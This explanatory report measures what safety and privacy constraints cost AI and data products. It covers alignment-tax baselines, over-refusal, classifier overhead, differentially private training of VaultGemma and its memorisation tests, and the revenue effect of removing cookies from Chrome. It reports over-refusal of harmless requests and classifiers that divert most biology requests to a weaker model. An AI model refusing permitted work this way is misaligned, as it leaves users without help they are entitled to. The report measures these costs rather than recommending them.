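# What safety and privacy constraints cost AI and data products, compared with what companies say they cost

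## What a safety or privacy tax is and how it is measured

AI systems and data products operate under constraints that protect their users or other people. Some come from law, such as data minimisation, which allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Developers choose others, such as training a chatbot to decline harmful requests or running a filter that screens requests before an answer goes out. Most of these constraints use resources or make the product less useful. A filter uses computing power and sometimes blocks a harmless question, and a recommendation system with less data about its users may make worse recommendations.

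Companies have an interest in how large others believe a safety or privacy tax is. A company that opposes a rule may warn that it will ruin a product, while one that adopted a safeguard voluntarily may prefer to call the tax trivial. Either claim can be true, so only measurement can show whether it is.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on a forum for AI safety and rationality, uses the term alignment tax (or safety tax) for how much more an aligned AI system costs than an unaligned one would. Aligned means roughly that the system does what people want without doing harm. The cost includes developers' time, computing and lost performance as well as money. This report uses "tax" more broadly for the measured loss that a safety or privacy constraint causes, compared with the same system without it. A company that publicly warns about a constraint is therefore predicting the size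 of a tax. The report uses "alignment tax" only for the general ability that a model loses when its developer trains it to be safe or to follow human preferences.

### The choice of baseline

The arithmetic is a subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes it for a language model as

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training,

with both scores from the same set of general tests. A positive result is a loss and a negative one a gain. The unconstrained system in the first term is the baseline, and the answer depends heavily on which system goes there.

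The size of a safety tax depends on what the restricted model is compared with. Suppose a chatbot scores 80 on a test with its safety filter on and 82 with it off. The tax is 2 points, and this is the only comparison that isolates the filter's effect. The tax is minus 10 points if the baseline is the developer's model from last year, which scored 70, and 5 points if it is a rival's less restricted model, which scores 85. If the developer would never have released the chatbot without the filter, there is no baseline score, and the filter has given customers a product they would otherwise lack.

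Comparing a new model with last year's raises a problem that economists who assess regulations have long dealt with. In its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2024), defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the rule. Its analysts must therefore compare a future with the rule to a future without it, not the world before and after. AI models improve from year to year anyway, so a filtered model can beat last year's unfiltered one even if the filter reduced its performance considerably. A before-and-after comparison can also overstate a rule's cost. EPA notes that a rule is likely to cost an industry less if the industry is already in decline, so a company whose sales were already falling cannot attribute the whole fall to a privacy law. The baseline also includes obligations that are certain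 to take effect anyway. If a court has already ordered a firm to delete some data, a new rule requiring the same deletion adds no cost.

A rival's product is a poor baseline because it differs in other ways too. Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, gives an example from OpenAI, where he then worked on alignment. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and those two were adopted more widely. Leike counts the restrictions as a tax but adds that the gap in adoption is only a correlation. Stable Diffusion was also free to download, which may have contributed to its wider adoption.

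No release is a realistic baseline because companies do sometimes choose between releasing a model with safeguards and withholding it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and said that a general release would have to wait for stronger safeguards. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. The safeguards in Fable 5 are therefore a loss to the public if the baseline is Mythos 5, but a gain if the baseline is April's limited release, because they made general release possible. EPA allows more than one baseline when no single picture of the world without the rule is reasonable, provided that analysts never combine results from different baselines. Analysts of safety taxes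 could likewise report the loss against the same model without the safeguards, and argue separately about whether the alternative was no release.

Even comparing versions of the same model is difficult, because developers rarely add safety training alone. A raw model that has only learned to predict text differs from the finished assistant in many other ways. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) reduced this problem by training two copies of one open base model. Both copies trained on the same 60,000 examples, plus 20,000 more that were ordinary instructions for one copy and English safety examples for the other. Both then answered harmless questions that sound sensitive, and a separate AI model judged which answer was more helpful. It rated the copy without safety training more helpful in 57.9% of the English comparisons, and in 41.6% on average across four other languages.

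Yoon and colleagues attribute the lower figure to safeguards that mostly failed to activate outside English, which left speakers of those languages with less protection. A constraint that does nothing has no tax, so a tax figure means little without a measure of the protection the constraint provides.

This kind of experiment requires access to the model, and a matched pair also requires the training recipe. Yoon and colleagues could not apply their method to closed commercial models. For those models, the company that issues the warning is usually also the only one that has the baseline.

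### What the number counts

People who agree on the baseline can still talk past each other, because "cost" may refer to test scores, computing, refused requests, revenue, development spending or lost time. Leike separates three kinds of alignment tax, which cover part of this ground:

- A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate answers.
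- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a raw model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. Most of that expense does not grow with the size of the model, so it becomes a smaller share of a larger project. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike doubts that much more capable models will see the same time savings, because they will need methods that did not yet exist when he wrote.

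He proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing the aligned model needs to regain its old score, an amount that can be converted into money. The usual method is best-of-n, in which the model answers the same question n times and a scoring step keeps the best answer. If the aligned model must always run best-of-2 to match the original, it produces two answers instead of one, and the tax is 100%.

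In Leike's next example, the model needs best-of-4 on only a tenth of its tasks. The post gives the tax as 40% (4 × 10%), but by his own definition it should be 30%. Out of 100 tasks, 90 take one answer each and 10 take four, for a total of 130 answers instead of 100. The 40% figure includes the one answer that the original model would have produced anyway for each of those 10 tasks. Counted that way, always running best-of-2 would be a 200% tax instead of 100%. Later in the post, a 1,000% tax raises an expense from 1% of a budget to 11%, which again counts only the extra.

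Extra computing can make up for a lower score, but it cannot recover an answer that a filter blocks, and ordinary benchmarks may miss that loss. Yoon and colleagues point out that standard test questions rarely trigger a model's safeguards, so they used borderline ones. A model can keep its full score in mathematics and still refuse to answer a nurse who asks about a lethal dose. Over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines, is therefore measured with its own tests.

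Refusal counts also miss some differences in helpfulness. On two of the three question sets that Yoon and colleagues used, the versions with and without safeguards refused at nearly the same rate in most settings, but an AI model used as a judge still rated their helpfulness differently. Where both versions answered, the most common reasons for its preference were how usable the information was and how much of the question it covered. The results depend on how that model judges helpfulness, although it picked the same winner as native speakers in 88–93% of the cases where neither called a tie.

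It is even harder to infer lost revenue from a laboratory test. Customers may not notice a two-point difference on a benchmark, or they may leave over a small difference in price. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because business customers can switch suppliers cheaply. That argument assumes that competitors do not bear the same tax, as he acknowledges when he ties the problem to the lack of enforced universal standards. The revenue a company loses by adopting a safeguard alone is therefore a poor guide to what it would lose under a rule that also binds its rivals. A warning about such a rule probably overstates the damage if it relies on losses from adopting the safeguard alone.

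The tax can also be negative. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) gave models two programming tests, with and without a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did noticeably better. A tax measured on one size of model may therefore not hold for another.

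### Randomised comparisons and uneven losses

Measuring how a constraint affects people, rather than test scores, requires comparing people, who also differ in other ways. If a company compares customers who choose an app's more private mode with those who don't, it is largely comparing cautious customers with less cautious ones.

A randomised comparison, or A/B test, avoids this problem. The company's software randomly gives each user either the constrained or the unconstrained version. With enough users, the two groups will be alike in age, spending habits and everything else, including traits that nobody recorded. If one group then spends less or leaves sooner, by more than chance would produce, the constraint caused the difference.

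The test measures the effect of constraining some users while the rest of the market stays the same. Advertisers can move their money to the users they can still track, which makes the constrained group look worse than it would if the rule covered everyone. A short test also misses slow changes in either direction, such as customers leaving over the course of a year or engineers finding a workaround.

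The result is usually an average, and the same average can describe very different situations. An average loss of 5% could mean that every user loses a twentieth of the product's value, or that 50 users in 1,000 lose all of it and the rest lose nothing. Claude Fable 5 at its launch was closer to the second case. Its safety classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for misuse, hand flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the company had set the classifiers to catch most requests about biology and chemistry. A novelist could use Fable 5 for months without noticing them, while a biologist would get answers from Opus 4.8 for most professional work, so the 5% figure was almost no guide to how much the safeguards affected biologists.

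Training may spread its costs just as unevenly. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a geometric account of why. A model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. If safety corresponds to one direction in that space and each ability to another, then the tax rate for an ability is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions:

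tax rate = cos²(angle between safety and the ability).

When the directions for safety and an ability are at a right angle, the rate is zero, and a developer can make the model safer without affecting the ability. At 60 degrees the rate is 0.25, and holding the ability exactly constant still allows √(1 − 0.25), or about 87%, of the safety gain that the same amount of change to the model could otherwise produce. Different abilities lie at different angles to safety, so a single round of training can damage one ability and leave another unchanged.

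Squaring removes the sign in the formula, so a high rate shows that safety and an ability are entangled but not whether the ability will get worse or better. The theory also assumes that models store such traits as straight directions. Young notes that earlier experiments are consistent with the theory but does not claim them as evidence for it, since they would also be consistent with other theories of the trade-off.

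### Restating a computing tax as delay

One way to judge a percentage increase in computing is to ask how long the falling price of AI would take to offset it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They found that this cost falls about 13-fold a year.

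If a constraint raises running costs by a fraction h, the constrained system will cost what the unconstrained one costs today after t years, where 13^t = 1 + h. Solving for t gives

t = ln(1 + h) / ln 13.

Anthropic measured an overhead of 23.7% for an early safety classifier. That is equivalent to ln 1.237 / ln 13 = 0.083 of a year, or about 30 days. An overhead of 1% comes to about a day and a half. These are this report's own rough conversions, meant to give a sense of scale. Roodman and Bye don't publish any, and they caution against reading their own numbers as exact.

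The rate of decline is not constant, either. They find that the cost of a given level of performance falls at 75-fold a year when the level is new and at 4.7-fold two years later. The delay shifts accordingly:

| Extra computing | Days of delay if cost falls 75-fold a year | 13-fold | 4.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| 23.7% | 18 | 30 | 50 |
| 30% | 22 | 37 | 62 |
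| 100% | 59 | 99 | 163 |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower overall decline in prices, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. The order of magnitude stays the same, since falling prices would still offset the 23.7% overhead in 34 to 48 days, and one that doubles the bill in a few months.

These delay estimates have limits. They rest on a trend in prices, and Roodman and Bye suggest that part of the early drop may reflect a premium that companies charge until competitors catch up. A developer's own computing costs may fall more slowly. The delay is also permanent, because an unconstrained rival's prices fall at the same pace and stay lower. In the table, a 10% overhead puts a company two weeks behind, and Leike thinks the same overhead might lose a company many of its customers. Both can be true, because a customer comparing prices today gains nothing if the more expensive company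 will match its rival's current prices in two weeks. A price lag also differs from the months of safety work before a launch, when customers cannot buy the product at any price.

### What a testable warning contains

No measurement could disprove a company's warning that "this rule will destroy our service." If the service survives, the company can say that the damage is still to come, or that it fell on some group nobody looked at. An invented example of a warning that could be tested is that twelve months after the rule takes effect, advertising revenue per visitor at small news sites will be at least 20% lower than it would have been without the rule, even if the sites adopt the replacement tools now on sale.

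The invented version specifies an outcome, which matters because a constraint can reduce revenue without affecting accuracy. It gives the size of the loss relative to the same sites without the rule. It also identifies who bears the loss, so that nobody can hide a large loss for a few in an average across everyone, or present those few as typical. The date prevents anyone from postponing the prediction indefinitely.

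Real warnings seem most likely to omit the clause about replacement tools, and past regulation suggests that this clause can decide the result. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) compared the predicted costs of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with later assessments of the same rules. The predictions were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. Where the cost per unit was lower than predicted, unanticipated technological innovation appears to have been an important factor, according to the version published in 2000. Some of the other errors arose because firms did not fully comply and so did not pay the full cost. These rules did not govern software, and 25 is a small sample. Still, a forecast that holds technology fixed on the day a rule begins assumes that the company will not try to adapt. A company that expects its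 attempts to adapt to fail can say so in the warning and explain why.

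## Training a language model with differential privacy: VaultGemma

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, and those passages can contain names, phone numbers or passwords. Differential privacy (DP) limits this leakage by putting a mathematical cap on how much any one training record can change the finished model. It also makes the model worse. Google estimated how much worse in September 2025, when it released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with DP from the start. Because Google published the method, the scores and the model itself, outsiders have been able to test the loss in quality and the privacy protection.

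### How private training works

Two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), state the strength of a DP guarantee. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and any set O of possible results of training. The guarantee is that

Pr[training on D gives a result in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a result in O] + δ.

Suppose a model trained without a certain record has a 1% chance of completing a certain phone number. With ε = 2, adding the record can raise that chance to at most 7.4%, because e² is about 7.4. With ε = 8, the chance could rise to almost 100%, so the formal guarantee rules out very little. Delta is a small allowance for the guarantee failing, about one in nine billion for VaultGemma.

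Developers usually get such a guarantee by changing the training loop. In ordinary training, a program repeatedly takes a batch of examples and works out a gradient, which is a list of the small changes to the model's parameters that would improve its predictions on them. The private version, DP-SGD, adds some steps, which McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, set out roughly as follows:

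1. Pick a batch of examples, usually at random, and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. Clip every gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no example can pull on the model harder than that.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and use the result to update the model.

A separate calculation, called a privacy accountant, works out the ε and δ that the whole run has used up.

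An invented model with two parameters illustrates the effect of the noise. The maximum gradient length is 1, and a batch of four examples has the gradients (3, 4), (0.6, 0), (0, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8). The first has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The other three are already shorter than 1, so they don't change. The clipped gradients add up to (0.8, 2.0), and the model learns from their average, (0.2, 0.5). If the noise added to the sum has a standard deviation of 2, dividing by four reduces that to 0.5, which is as large as the larger number in the average.

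If the batch grows a hundredfold to 400 examples with the same mix of gradients, the sum grows to (80, 200). The noise can stay at 2, because it only has to hide one example and no example contributes more than 1. After division by 400, the average is still (0.2, 0.5), but the noise in it is 0.005 instead of 0.5. The noise left in the average gradient is called the noise-batch ratio.

However, larger batches need more computing per step. They also include each example in more steps, so keeping ε the same eventually requires more noise. McKenna and colleagues find that increasing the batch size brings diminishing returns unless the dataset or ε also grows.

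### The scaling laws

McKenna and colleagues, who work at Google, wanted to know how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model, larger batches and more steps. The computing that a run needs is roughly

6 × parameters × examples per batch × tokens per example × steps,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Every increase in batch size therefore has to come out of something else.

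The researchers trained versions of BERT, an older Google language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. They trained without noise and at 18 noise levels, using three learning rates, up to 128,000 steps and a fixed batch size of 1,024 examples. To avoid training with enormous batches, they assumed that the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) depends on privacy and batch size mainly through the noise-batch ratio. They then used the accountant to find which combinations of ε, dataset and batch size would produce each ratio.

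Their main predictions interpolate between the measured points, but they also fitted a formula. With M for the number of parameters and N for the number of training examples processed (steps times batch size), it is

loss = E + a / M^0.47 + b / N^0.12 + c × q^0.95 × M^0.07.

E, a, b and c are constants, and q is the noise-batch ratio converted to a scale from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. The first three terms have the same form as in scaling laws for ordinary models, where larger models and more training both help. The last term is the penalty for noise, which increases slightly with model size. At the same noise-batch ratio, the penalty is about 38% higher for a model 100 times larger. McKenna and colleagues preferred the interpolation for their main results because they had chosen the S-curve to fit the data rather than from theory.

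With 10^22 arithmetic operations and data from 100 million people, the best private model has about 10^8 parameters, while the best ordinary model would have about 10^10. Developers usually train ordinary models on about 20 tokens per parameter, but a private model with an ε between 1 and 10 does best with 1,000 to 100,000.

More computing also stops helping at some point, and that point depends on how many people are in the data. These are the best configurations at ε = 4, at the point where further computing brings little improvement:

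| People in the data | Computing (operations) | Parameters | Batch size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | 1.1 × 10^17 | 4.6 million | 4,100 | 6.65 |
| 1 million | 8.8 × 10^18 | 19 million | 23,000 | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 3.8 × 10^20 | 49 million | 220,000 | 2.81 |
| 100 million | 4.4 × 10^22 | 330 million | 880,000 | 1.66 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 | 330 million | 880,000 | 1.23 |

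In the full results, having ten times as many people in the data allowed ε to be about sixteen times smaller at the same loss, a pattern McKenna and colleagues do not mention. Training on data from ten million people at ε = 64 gives the same loss as training on data from 100 million at ε = 4, and the other tenfold steps in the data match in the same way to within 0.01. A company with a billion users should therefore lose much less model quality for the same privacy than a start-up with a hundred thousand, so a warning about that loss may be right for the start-up but wrong for the large company.

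The loss from differential privacy also depends on how well the developer adapts the training. A BERT model with 335 million parameters, trained roughly as the ordinary scaling laws recommend, did very badly under most privacy budgets. Better configurations reached comparable results with between a fifth and a hundredth of the compute. A company that adds clipping and noise to its existing training program without adjusting the configuration will measure a real loss, but much of it may come from the configuration.

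Weakening the privacy guarantee does not easily solve the problem either. An ε of 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against someone working out whether a record was in the training data, yet the best ratio of tokens to parameters at that setting still looked more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the ratio in ordinary training.

One experiment cast some doubt on the method. At a fixed, fairly high noise-batch ratio, small batches gave a lower loss than large ones, and McKenna and colleagues could not explain why. But batches of 2,048 and 8,192 performed almost the same, which is some reason to trust the predictions for large batches. VaultGemma was a later and better test, and its final loss came within 1% of the prediction from an updated version of the scaling laws.

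### VaultGemma's scores

The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, describes a training run of 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. That is 53 trillion tokens, or about 53,000 per parameter. The noise-batch ratio was 0.614 / 517,989, or roughly 1 in 840,000. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence.

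Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which it calls the non-private counterpart, and with OpenAI's older GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gap to Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 | 28.51 |
| HellaSwag (how a text continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 | 21.95 |
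| ARC-e (easier school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 | 19.56 |
| ARC-c (harder school science) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 | 11.86 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 | 9.37 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 | 6.71 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – | 3.12 |

VaultGemma scores an average of 14.4 points lower than Gemma 3. On some tests, this gap understates the loss because a model can score points by guessing. The ARC questions mostly have four options, so guessing gets about 25%. On the harder ARC set, Gemma 3 scores 13 points above that level, while VaultGemma scores less than two points above it.

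In a post on Google's research blog, also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) wrote that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from "roughly 5 years ago". That lag, which Google volunteered, is far longer than the days or months of delay from the computing overheads in the previous section. If anything, the comparison is slightly generous to VaultGemma. GPT-2 1.5B dates from 2019, six years before VaultGemma, and its average is three points higher on the six tests given to both models, though each scores higher on three. GPT-2 also has 50% more parameters, which counts in VaultGemma's favour.

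Neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy. Gemma 3 has a newer design and training recipe than VaultGemma, which follows Gemma 2 and trained on Gemma 2's mixture of data, so some of the 14.4-point gap may come from those differences. The gap could also understate the effect of privacy, because VaultGemma used a very large amount of computing for its size, and an ordinary model given the same amount might have beaten it by more. A clean baseline would be a second VaultGemma trained on the same data for the same number of steps, without clipping or noise.

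Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, also tested Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data mixture but is about twice its size. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article, had it write the article, and used another AI model to split the text into individual claims and check them against the original. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims passed the check, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. On AI topics the figures were 43.2%, 51.9% and 49.4%. Each baseline is an imperfect match, since Gemma 3 1B is the right size and Gemma 2 2B has the right data, but VaultGemma scored well below both, so Gemma 3's newer recipe is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

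GPT-2 scored 39.1% on the same science articles, practically the same as VaultGemma's score. Wikipedia's editors wrote those articles after GPT-2's training data ended, while VaultGemma's training data probably included them. VaultGemma seems to have benefited very little from having the facts in its training data.

DP suppresses whatever depends on a few examples, whether that is a private phone number or an obscure but harmless fact, which fits the large drop on TriviaQA. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models tend to state something false when they have not learned a fact, which is more harmful than leaving it out. Noise spreads the model's predictions over more candidate words, some of which are wrong.

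Google said at the release that VaultGemma was, to its knowledge, the largest open language model trained from scratch with DP. No larger one appears to have followed by late 2026, and Ramesh and colleagues were still using VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) that September. McKenna and colleagues' estimates may explain why progress is slow. By those estimates, a developer could make the best use of a billion parameters by collecting data from a billion people, accepting an ε of about 10 and using about 10^23 operations. Under ordinary scaling laws, that much computing would suit a model with roughly 20 billion parameters.

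### Whether VaultGemma memorises

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested whether VaultGemma would reproduce its training data. They drew about a million samples from the data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted a match as exact if every token was right, and as approximate if up to 10% differed. VaultGemma produced no exact or approximate matches, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had reproduced some text in this test. Google wrote on the model's download page that this result "strongly validates" the training method.

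Diwan, Wang and Alabi used almost the same procedure in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026) and got a very different result. They chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and that always continue in the same way. They removed passages that a model could complete by repeating itself or by copying the prompt. Of the 14,460 that remained, VaultGemma completed 7.6% exactly. Llama 3.2 1B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed 10.7%, and Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9%.

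The two results are compatible because VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. Sinha and McKenna say that the model essentially does not learn information that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply information that many sequences contain. A random sample of a vast dataset will consist mostly of text that occurs once or a few times, which the guarantee protects best, whereas Diwan and colleagues looked for the text it protects worst.

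Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, calculate how quickly the protection weakens when a text is repeated in the training data. Their limits apply to any score between 0 and 1 that measures how well a model has memorised a text. With δ at zero, training on one copy of the text can raise the average score by at most tanh(ε/2), which is 0.76 when ε = 2. By their method for repeated text, the limit rises to 0.86 for two copies and 0.996 for five. These are worst-case limits, and real models usually stay far below them, but at five copies the guarantee no longer rules out anything of practical interest.

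To give better sources more weight, Google's engineers let a single document enter the training mixture up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units for the guarantee. A document that appeared seven times therefore has much weaker protection than ε = 2 suggests, even if it existed only once on the web. So does a person whose writing fills many sequences. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that a guarantee for each user would be better where the developer can tell which data belong to whom.

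Another of Ramesh and colleagues' experiments appears to conflict with the finding that VaultGemma, with ε = 2, can recite passages that occur as few as five times in the Pile. They trained the small version of GPT-2 on 30 made-up facts and found that with an ε of 13 or less it learned none of them, not even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. The noise-batch ratio probably accounts for much of the difference. A dataset of 30 facts cannot fill a batch of half a million sequences, so the noise in the small experiment stayed large relative to the batch. Two models with a similar ε can therefore differ greatly in what they learn and leak.

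The 7.6% should be read with caution because Diwan and colleagues could not see Google's training data and had to assume that it includes passages common in the Pile. That is plausible for text that appears widely on the web, and one completion was half of a SHA-1 hash, a long, seemingly random string that a model could not produce by chance. But text copied many times is often public anyway, such as software licences. Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names, and two answers contained details of real people that they could confirm online. They say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation.

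The comparison with Gemma 2 2B is the most informative part of the study, although Gemma 2 2B is larger, and larger models tend to memorise more. On repeated text, private training seems to have reduced exact memorisation by at most about 30%. Allowing five attempts per passage raised the rates to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B, a similar relative difference. Google's evidence still supports strong protection for text that occurs once, but its claim of no detectable memorisation does not extend to text that occurs many times. Removing duplicates before training would probably have extended the guarantee's protection to more of the data.

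### Private fine-tuning

Most developers who use DP with language models take a model already trained on public text and fine-tune it privately, which means training it briefly on sensitive data with DP. The model learned grammar and general knowledge without noise, so the noise can only affect what fine-tuning adds.

The losses do look smaller. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data. On science topics, 56.1% of GPT-J's claims were accurate after ordinary fine-tuning and 53.5% after private fine-tuning with ε = 8, a loss of 2.6 points, compared with about 11 for VaultGemma on the same kind of test. The noise did not noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge.

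Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) report an even smaller loss in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*. At JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, they fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter code-completion model on the company's own code. They trained only a small set of added parameters to reduce the noise. The private model scored 74.8 on a measure of how closely its suggestions matched the real code, and the ordinary one scored 75.3.

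These small gaps can mislead, because fine-tuning itself often improves a model by only a few points. If a company fine-tunes on private data to gain four points and loses three of them to privacy, the exercise has largely failed even though the final score is only three points lower. A better measure is the share of the improvement that survives:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Private | Ordinary | Share of gain kept |
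|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, match with real code (ε ≈ 30) | 69.3 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 92% |
| JetBrains, longest run of matching lines | 0.532 | 0.613 | 0.643 | 73% |
| JetBrains, quality rated by an AI model | 0.676 | 0.730 | 0.753 | 70% |
| GPT-J, science articles (ε = 16) | 52.1 | 53.6 | 56.1 | 38% |
| GPT-J, science articles (ε = 8) | 52.1 | 53.5 | 56.1 | 35% |
| GPT-J, AI articles (ε = 16) | 32.9 | 33.8 | 37.7 | 19% |
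| GPT-J, AI articles (ε = 8) | 32.9 | 31.6 | 37.7 | none |

The shares are this report's calculation and are rough for GPT-J, where the differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The JetBrains model kept most of its gain, while GPT-J lost most of its own. The AI articles covered products that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained, so it had to learn new facts from a few mentions, which is what DP makes hardest. The JetBrains model had already learned the programming language and mainly had to learn the company's coding habits, which recur throughout its code.

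The JetBrains result also has a much looser guarantee. With ε ≈ 30, the factor e^ε is about ten trillion, so the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. Grigorenko and colleagues defend the choice by testing an attack that tries to tell whether a given piece of code was in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.901 against the ordinary model and 0.606 against the private one. This is good practical evidence, but it covers only one attack, and the two models differ in more than privacy. The private model trained on 80,000 examples, because more would have exceeded the privacy budget, while the ordinary one trained on eight million. Some of the drop in the attack's success may come from the shorter training, which also makes the small loss in quality more impressive. JetBrains used the model only for research and has not put it into a product.

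The untuned model is not always the right baseline either. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) compares ordinary and private fine-tuning of two small models on medical text. Both models got worse at general test questions, but most of the loss came from adapting a strong model to the medical material, and DP added to it. Comparing the private model with the original would therefore attribute to privacy a loss that ordinary fine-tuning also causes.

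Testing on the training data causes a different error because it counts memorisation as quality. In the same study, GPT-2 predicted clinical notes with a perplexity of about 52 before fine-tuning (perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better). Private versions reached between 27 and 33. The ordinary version reached 7.7 on its training notes but did worse on unseen notes, so part of that low figure was memorisation. The private versions' perplexities on the two sets of notes differed by no more than 0.1. A company that used 7.7 as its baseline would count preventing memorisation, which DP is meant to do, as a loss of quality.

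Google has trained models with DP to suggest the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard app. Conditions for DP are more favourable in this deployed use because, under the scaling laws, it works better with small models and many users, and Gboard has both. DP therefore probably reduces performance only slightly there, although this is an inference from experiments on BERT, not a measurement of the keyboard.

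Google now promotes private fine-tuning to businesses that want to adapt a model to their own records. In the conference talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as proof that differential privacy "works at production scale". It did work at that scale, in that a very large training run finished with its privacy guarantee intact. VaultGemma's lower scores make a weaker case for differential privacy, but a business that privately fine-tunes an ordinary Gemma model avoids most of that loss in performance.

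Private fine-tuning also gives less protection, because it covers only the records used in the last round of training. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that it can create a false sense of security, since the original model may already have memorised personal details from the web. A hospital that wants to protect its patients' notes may find that acceptable, but people whose details were in the public text remain unprotected. A rule meant to protect them would have to cover the first round of training, where the measured drop in performance is much larger.

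## Removing third-party cookies from Chrome

Advertising pays for much of the web, and third-party cookies affect how much each ad earns. When someone visits a newspaper's website, an advertising firm with code on the page can store a cookie in their browser and later recognise that browser on other sites. A shoe shop can then show ads to people who looked at its shoes last week, a practice called retargeting. It can also find out whether they came back to buy. The same cookies let firms that most people have never heard of track their browsing across sites.

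In August 2019 Google began developing Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools to replace third-party cookies in its Chrome browser. Estimates of the loss to publishers, the websites that sell advertising space, ranged from 4% to more than half of their advertising revenue. Google later set up an industry-wide experiment, supervised by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which competitors and academics used to produce their own figures.

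### The early estimates

Google's own early estimate of the lost revenue was high. *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (Ravichandran and Korula, 2019) describes a 96-day experiment in which Google turned off personalised ads for a small random share of users on sites that sell ad space through Google Ad Manager. Average revenue from those users fell by 52% across the 500 publishers that earned the most through Ad Manager. The median publisher lost 64%, and news sites lost 62% on average. A handful of publishers lost less than 10%.

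Garrett Johnson, a marketing professor at Boston University, had also arrived at 52% in a study with Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du. As he explains in AdExchanger's *Marketing Professor Garrett Johnson Wants You To Know That Cookies Increase Ad Revenue*, they studied the 0.23% of people who had opted out of behavioural advertising through an industry scheme called AdChoices. After they adjusted for differences such as the ad's position, the time of day and the user's browser and region, ads shown to these people sold for about half as much as ads shown to others. The exact match with Google's figure is partly a coincidence, because Google measured publishers' total revenue rather than ad prices, and people who opt out may be unusual in ways the data did not record.

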